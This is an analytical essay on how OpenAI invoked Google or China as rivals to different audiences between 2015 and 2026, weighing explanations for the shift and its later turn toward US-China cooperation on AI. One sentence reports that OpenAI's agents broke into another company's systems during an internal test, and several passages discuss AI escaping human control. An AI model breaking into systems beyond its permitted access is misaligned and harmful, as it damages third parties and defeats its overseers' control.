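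Hassabis had more power than when OpenAI's founders were so afraid of him. Since 2023 he has run DeepMind and Google Brain as one organisation with thousands of staff. One entrepreneur described the contest to Kahn and colleagues as "Demis vs. Sam" and doubted that Altman was a match for Hassabis in the long term.

Competition is a reasonable argument for worrying less about Google than before. OpenAI's founders thought Google might have no serious competitor, but by 2025 it had at least two, including OpenAI. With several labs close together, no single lab was about to gain power over everyone else. That balance could disappear if one lab pulled ahead. Automating AI research is one way that might happen, and Altman's October memo proposed a bet on it.

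OpenAI's founders had feared that Google was ahead in AI and that whoever won the race to build it might become a dictator. OpenAI kept the first fear in its complaints about Google, but moved the second to its warnings about authoritarian states and stopped raising the possibility that an American company could become the dictator. It still warns in its principles against power "in the hands of the few", but without naming a company.

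The founders' 2017 objection also applied to OpenAI itself, while complaining about a bigger competitor requires much less of a company. In September OpenAI urged the Europeans to prevent customer lock-in. In December Altman told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT's personalisation was "extremely sticky" and that its new browser might be a good "moat", a business term for something that keeps competitors out. Customers who stay because they like a product are freer than customers whose phone maker has signed a contract with Google, but someone whose chatbot has stored years of personal details may find it nearly as hard to leave.

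## What the cases share, and competing explanations of the change

Over ten years, people at OpenAI named different rivals to different listeners. These are the main cases:

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Named rival | Evidence offered | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Musk | Google | None | Backing for a new lab |
| Summer 2017 (reported) | Altman | US intelligence officials | A Chinese AGI project | "I've heard things" | Billions in public money |
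| January 2018 | Musk, with Karpathy's figures | OpenAI's founders | Google | Conference papers, DeepMind's budget | Attach OpenAI to Tesla |
| May 2023 | Altman | US senators | "China or somebody else", in passing | None | Licences, audits, global rules |
| 2023 | Aschenbrenner | Board members | Foreign spies | OpenAI's weak security | Better protection of secrets |
| July 2024 | Altman | *Washington Post* readers | Authoritarian states | Putin's remark, China's 2030 plan | Security, infrastructure, export rules, a global body |
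| March 2025 | Lehane | White House | PRC | R1, the 2030 goal, Chinese law | Relief from state laws, training data, infrastructure, government contracts |
| April 2025 | Turley | Federal court | Google | Google's refusal to share search results | Access to search data |
| May 2025 | Lehane | Foreign governments | "Autocratic" AI | None | Partnerships and money for Stargate |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | European Commission | Google and other platforms | Its difficulties in competing | Data access, less lock-in |
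| October 2025 | Lehane | White House | PRC | China's new power capacity | 100 gigawatts a year, tax credits |
| December 2025 | Altman | OpenAI's staff | Google | Gemini 3 | Put ChatGPT first |

In most of these cases, the speaker wanted something OpenAI was short of and named a rival that the listener already distrusted or could act against. Musk could fund a lab to compete with Google, a court could make Google share its data, and only a government could tighten chip controls on China.

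Most of the evidence concerned the rival's strength or ambition. Karpathy's figures on Google and Lehane's on Chinese power plants are among the most solid in the table, but neither set shows that the requested help would change who wins.

Two cases from 2023 fit the pattern badly. Altman spent much of his Senate hearing asking for regulation, although the senators were keen to discuss China. Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies and wanted security measures that would have required time and money from the company.

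The table probably also makes the split between rivals look neater than it was. The early emails about Google came out in a lawsuit over who controlled OpenAI, while the company wrote most of the texts about China for publication. Executives may have had private worries about China in 2024 and 2025 that never became public.

### Did the threat change?

The dates are a problem for the explanation that OpenAI talked more about China because China had become more dangerous. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, six months after Altman's op-ed, and the reported meetings of 2017 came seven years before the op-ed. R1 can explain why OpenAI's language became harsher in 2025, particularly on copyright, but not why the company started talking more about China.

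The threat of espionage is harder to date. Musk raised it in 2017, Aschenbrenner in 2023 and Altman in 2024, but no public evidence shows whether Chinese attempts to steal from OpenAI increased over that time. The one theft the press has described in detail had no known link to China.

If OpenAI used this language in response to Chinese models, the language should have been harshest in the second half of 2026. In February, Altman told CNBC that Chinese technology companies' progress was "remarkable" and that they were "near the frontier" in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched frontier models. But Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September, set out OpenAI's whole policy agenda without mentioning China.

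A defender of this explanation could answer that a different threat had grown faster. Two months before Lehane's statement, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Lehane was mainly concerned with models that escape human control and AI that speeds up AI research. People can reasonably talk about whichever danger seems most pressing, but Chinese models had improved a great deal since March 2025, and he said less about them.

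### Did the audience change?

In 2015 OpenAI wanted little from the US government. By 2025 the government could regulate it, buy from it and help finance its data centres. This explanation fits the timing best. It accounts for the 2017 meetings, when Altman reportedly wanted public money, as well as the op-ed and the submissions. It also explains why OpenAI kept complaining about Google to a court and to European regulators.

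But OpenAI does not always warn about China when it writes for a government audience. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law published in June, is addressed to the same policymakers as Lehane's submissions and does not name China either. It does call for stronger export controls and an end to "known loopholes", which policymakers in Washington would understand to be about China. So OpenAI still treated China as a rival in June 2026, but it had stopped using the rivalry to justify its other proposals.

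### Did OpenAI choose the argument because it works?

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Both parties respond to such appeals. Abiri cites the May 2025 Senate hearing where Altman testified. At that hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In January 2025, President Biden had said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI.

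Other companies had learned this long before Altman's op-ed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same rivalry to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts. OpenAI started this kind of lobbying later, at least in public.

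The argument had been available since 2017, so its appeal in Washington doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI waited until 2024 to use it publicly. The company also needed something to ask Washington for, and its need for data centres on a national scale and for protection from state laws came later.

Whether warnings about China get results is less clear than Sacks's remark suggests. Google made similar requests to OSTP but barely mentioned China, and the Action Plan gave both companies faster permits but nothing on copyright. If the warnings were decisive, OpenAI should have done noticeably better than Google where their requests overlapped, and there is little sign that it did. The comparison is rough, because officials read both submissions and OpenAI's warnings could have helped Google. Lobbyists may also use an argument because they believe it works, even if it doesn't.

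### Did the people change?

Kwon barely mentioned China in his August 2024 letter against California's safety bill, while Lehane made it a main theme of his letter to Newsom a year later. The change of author may well have mattered, but DeepSeek also released R1 and Trump replaced Biden between the two letters, so comparing them is not enough to tell how much each change contributed.

Altman wrote his op-ed under Biden, whose officials were at least as preoccupied with China as Trump's. *Axios* reporters, quoted by Transformer, wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". The new administration changed the policy for competing with China. Biden's officials wanted to keep advanced chips out of the country, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. Lehane expressed a very similar idea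 in March 2025 when he wrote that America should be "winning diffusion". The change of administration therefore helps to explain what OpenAI asked for, but much less about why it chose China as the rival.

The later texts are stronger evidence against this explanation. Trump was president when Lehane signed both the March 2025 submission, which mentions China repeatedly, and the September 2026 statement, which does not mention it.

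The change of audience, together with what OpenAI needed from that audience at the time, seems to explain the most. The argument's popularity in Washington accounts for much of the wording, and R1 for the sharper tone of 2025. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them Altman and Lehane may have believed what they said.

### What OpenAI asked for at its own expense

A company that asks for something costly to itself gives better evidence of conviction than one that asks for a tax credit. Lehane's March 2025 submission asks for little that would be costly to OpenAI. He suggested wider controls on chips for China, but chipmakers would bear that cost. He was less enthusiastic about controls that would affect OpenAI directly, writing of "controls on model weights—if any". He also proposed to bar China from American AI systems, but OpenAI had already blocked developers in China.

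There are two partial exceptions. He listed a ban on supporting military or intelligence missions for "human rights violators" among the security requirements that data centres in favoured countries "could" face. If the government defined that phrase strictly, the ban would rule out some paying customers. He also proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts" of computing power, which would be a real expense for OpenAI. He justified this proposal by citing the needs of local industries such as agriculture, and did not mention China.

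OpenAI asked for heavier burdens on itself in 2023 and again in 2026, and both times the main reason it gave was the danger of AI. In 2023 Altman wanted licences and audits. In the June 2026 plan, OpenAI wanted Congress to require:

- an evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before the public release of any of the most capable models;
- a yearly independent audit of large developers;
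- reports of serious safety incidents;
- penalties for companies that break the rules.

The plan has limits that suit OpenAI. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. Even so, the plan differs greatly from the "purely voluntary" partnership Lehane proposed in March 2025, which would have protected companies from liability. By September 2026 he was also endorsing four California bills, and he acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them.

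Lehane gave national leadership as a reason on both occasions. In 2025 he wrote that state safety rules could undermine America's lead. In 2026 he wrote that the United States "cannot win the AI era on capability alone" because people will not adopt technology they don't trust. He concluded that strong safeguards were essential to American leadership. He may be right, but if the same goal can justify both fewer rules and more, Congress cannot use it to choose between them.

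When a company asks for a policy that would burden it, that is good evidence that it means what it says. A request that would help the company is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because an executive who sincerely thinks America must stay ahead will naturally think that a bigger OpenAI helps. Anthropic made a request of the first kind in its March 2025 submission, which cited China as a reason for stricter security at frontier labs, including its own.

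### "When the Chips are Down"

The most relevant academic study is "When the Chips are Down", an unpublished paper of 28 April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Its subtitle describes technology companies and their allies as "power brokers" in the race between the United States and China. According to Liu, who drew on it for the article in Transformer, the paper traces how the technology industry had used the idea of a race with China to promote its policies, from export controls and military partnerships to lighter regulation. It is a history of the argument and the people who made it, and does not test the argument's effects through experiments or statistics.

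Their most useful finding is that the story of a contest between democracies and authoritarian states has been used to support opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping chips from China. Under Trump, Nvidia and David Sacks used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible. Companies used it to argue for military contracts in one period and against safety laws in another. This suggests that people start with a policy and then look for an argument, though it could also mean that people who share a worry disagree about the remedy.

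Two of Liu's three pieces of evidence about OpenAI are the 2017 meetings, for which she relies on *The New Yorker*, and political spending by the company's president. In August 2025 Brockman, the president, launched Leading the Future with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. This super PAC (a group that can spend without limit on elections) raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The spending is by Brockman and an investor, so it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI.

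The third is the March 2025 submission, in which, Liu writes, China appears more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. The count is right if it includes "PRC" and "CCP", since Lehane used the word "China" itself only a few times. The claim about every policy proposal is true of his five main headings, but not of everything under them. He connected government adoption of AI to China in his opening summary, then argued for it over two pages without mentioning China. He also wanted tax-favoured savings plans to cover training for electricians, but did not explain what that had to do with China. About half of the references come in the first five pages, before the detailed proposals begin. This suggests that he used China largely as a frame for proposals that already had other reasons behind them.

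A study of this design can show that many people used an argument and stood to gain from it, but is less able to show that the argument changed policy. Comparing similar requests made with and without the argument, such as OpenAI's and Google's, would help test this. Looking for companies that invoked China also makes it easy to miss those that lobbied successfully without doing so.

Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. Hashim, who helped write the study, edits Transformer, which promoted it. Readers could reasonably suspect a preference for safety rules and international agreements. However, Liu's criticism extended to groups the foundation funds,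 which she named among those that seem to have shaped Biden's approach to China.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a stronger claim earlier. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of a race for global dominance in significant respects "a fiction", and wrote that the actual race to AGI was "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 partly supports him. Competition from Google and Anthropic led it to declare a code red, but so did competition from DeepSeek, so at least one Chinese lab is already in the commercial race, whatever its government wants.

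### Is China racing to AGI?

Most of the available evidence suggests that the Chinese government was not trying to reach AGI first, at least until recently. AGI barely appears in its published plans. China's main economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, technologies that spread through an economy over decades rather than securing victory for whoever has them first. Liu points out that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean AI with many applications.

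Beijing's actions suggest the same. A state project to build AGI by the method American labs favour would need a huge amount of computing power in one place, and Liu reports no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise it. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that openly aim for AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese developers concentrated on cheaper models, on getting people to use them, and on robots, cars and phones.

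The most telling detail in that article is that Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, to protect China's own chip industry, after Washington relaxed its controls on it. A government that expected a decisive race within months or a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. One that expected a longer contest might refuse them, because dependence on American suppliers would be a weakness.

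*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* is blunter, and presents an excerpt from OpenAI's letter to OSTP as an example of a misleading account. Rendall and colleagues also note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had reportedly told officials that China had such a project.

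Some evidence points the other way. The founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba do talk about AGI. Abiri recounts that in October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials at a study session to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Published plans are also poor evidence about secret programmes. What people knew in early 2026 may soon be out of date, since governments everywhere have had reason to reconsider AGI as the models improved.

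### The case for concern

The best reply to the critics is that China is a serious competitor in AI, whatever Beijing means by AGI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China's rise in AI as a broad national effort that combines state-backed industrial policy with leading companies, a large scientific workforce, plentiful data and a vast home market. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Bank of China has announced a 1 trillion yuan investment (roughly $140 billion). DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched the leading American models on difficult reasoning, probably with much less computing power, and Kimi K3 later caught up with the frontier.

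Together, these facts make it plausible that a Chinese company will build AGI before an American one does, or at about the same time. Even if the state is not aiming for AGI and DeepSeek builds it because Liang wants to, the party can still take control of it, and Chinese law would help. A government that now sees AI as a utility like electricity could change its mind within months of seeing what a stronger system could do. Anyone who waits for proof that Beijing is racing may get it too late to respond. This would be a good reason for concern even if every American who raised it profited from doing so.

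The concern about China supports some requests much better than others. It supports the claim that China could plausibly develop advanced AI first, and China's record on surveillance and censorship gives some reason to think that outcome would be worse. It does not show that fair use for AI training or a tax credit for data centres would decide which country succeeds first. Security at the labs is the clearest example of a request it does support, because stolen secrets are worth more to Chinese companies if they are close behind.

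It also does not show that racing is the right response. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race: America might lose it, it might lead to war, and both countries might lose control of what they build. The last danger remains even if the better government wins. They also fear that American talk of a race will provoke one, and there is some anecdotal support for this. Samm Sacks told Transformer that she was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance". She said a Chinese participant at a meeting there remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

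### Motive and truth

None of the four explanations bears directly on whether OpenAI was right about China, because a claim can be both true and useful to the person who makes it. Chinese law allows the government to demand user data, whether or not OpenAI has anything to sell. Similarly, OpenAI's interest in the data did not make the claims about Google's power in search false, and a court had already found that Google was a monopolist.

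A speaker's motive matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word for a claim. In 2017 officials could judge Altman's "I've heard things" only by how much they trusted him, until one of them looked into it. OpenAI's reports of distillation by DeepSeek depend only partly on the company's word, so its motive matters less. Lehane's motive for quoting China's new power capacity hardly matters, because the figures are in public statistics.

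A company's motives also affect which facts it mentions. A submission can mislead even if every figure in it is accurate, for instance by covering electricity, where China is ahead, and leaving out chips, where it is behind. So a reader who has checked each fact in Lehane's texts still has to consider what an author with less at stake would have added.

The critics also have interests that could influence their views. Nvidia disliked export controls because it wanted to sell chips to China, but that does not settle whether the controls work. Researchers who depend on funding from a foundation concerned about AI catastrophes may be more inclined to think cooperation is possible, but they may still be right about Beijing's plans.

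### OpenAI on China in late 2026

OpenAI's tone had begun to change by the spring. On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in China, Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a US-led global body to govern AI, with China as a member. He said that AI in some ways "transcends" ordinary trade disputes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fourteen months earlier he had put China in a tier of countries with no access to democratic AI. The two proposals are compatible, since countries can agree on safety rules without sharing models, but in 2025 he had not proposed any cooperation between the two governments.

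By September the two governments were preparing for Xi to visit Washington, and Altman went further than Lehane had. On 12 September he told *Fortune* that a deal on AI should win Trump and Xi the Nobel peace prize. He argued that supremacy was not worth the risk of both countries losing control of AI, and he thought an agreement would be easy to write, "like a one-page document". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which quotes him and was reprinted by ChinaTechNews, is much more doubtful about a deal. The two countries had held no official talks on AI since 2024, when they agreed only that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

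One page may be enough to state a principle, but it would not be enough to explain how each side could check the other's compliance, which is the hard part of any agreement between governments that distrust each other. OpenAI seems to have known this. On 21 September it proposed international standards for testing models and for classifying and reporting incidents. The proposal came just after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to Curi's *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (2026). OpenAI wanted Washington to lead the work through CAISI. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raises the question of whether Beijing would trust the United States to write the standards. The question is fair, since CAISI's published tests had already ranked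 Chinese models below American ones.

The next day Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said she was "cautiously optimistic" about the US working with China (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*).

On 23 September Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him recalling times when countries that "don't always like each other very much" cooperated when faced with a powerful new technology. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that Altman saw two main dangers, losing control of the future to AI and a concentration of power in too few hands. He said that "no one person or company or country" should be able to use AI to impose its worldview on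 others. This warning covered all three without naming a specific one, whereas OpenAI's founders had worried about a person and a company, and Lehane about a country.

He also told the council that competition was no excuse for rash decisions, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, thought this undercut the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race. It does undercut that claim if a company can slow down without letting China win. If OpenAI had a comfortable lead, it could pause now and still be right to worry about a closer contest later, but it had spent 2025 telling Washington that the American lead was narrow.

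OpenAI became friendlier to Beijing just as the two governments began to talk, and that timing supports the explanation that the company was again telling its audience what it wanted to hear. The content of its message fits that explanation only partly, because Altman was asking for more than Trump was publicly willing to give. The day before Altman's speech, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Altman had also called for cooperation with Chinese researchers in 2023, when few in Congress would have welcomed it.

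The talks were modest. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI, agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and planned another round for November. He says in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) that the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", with no winner or loser. This friendlier description of the race would also serve China's interests by helping it get looser chip controls, which were among Xi's main requests that week.

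In October, according to Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026), a Beijing AI safety group met OpenAI employees in San Francisco, and their topics included how countries might together slow the development of advanced AI. That same month in Dublin, OpenAI's finance chief advised businesses to use more Western models.
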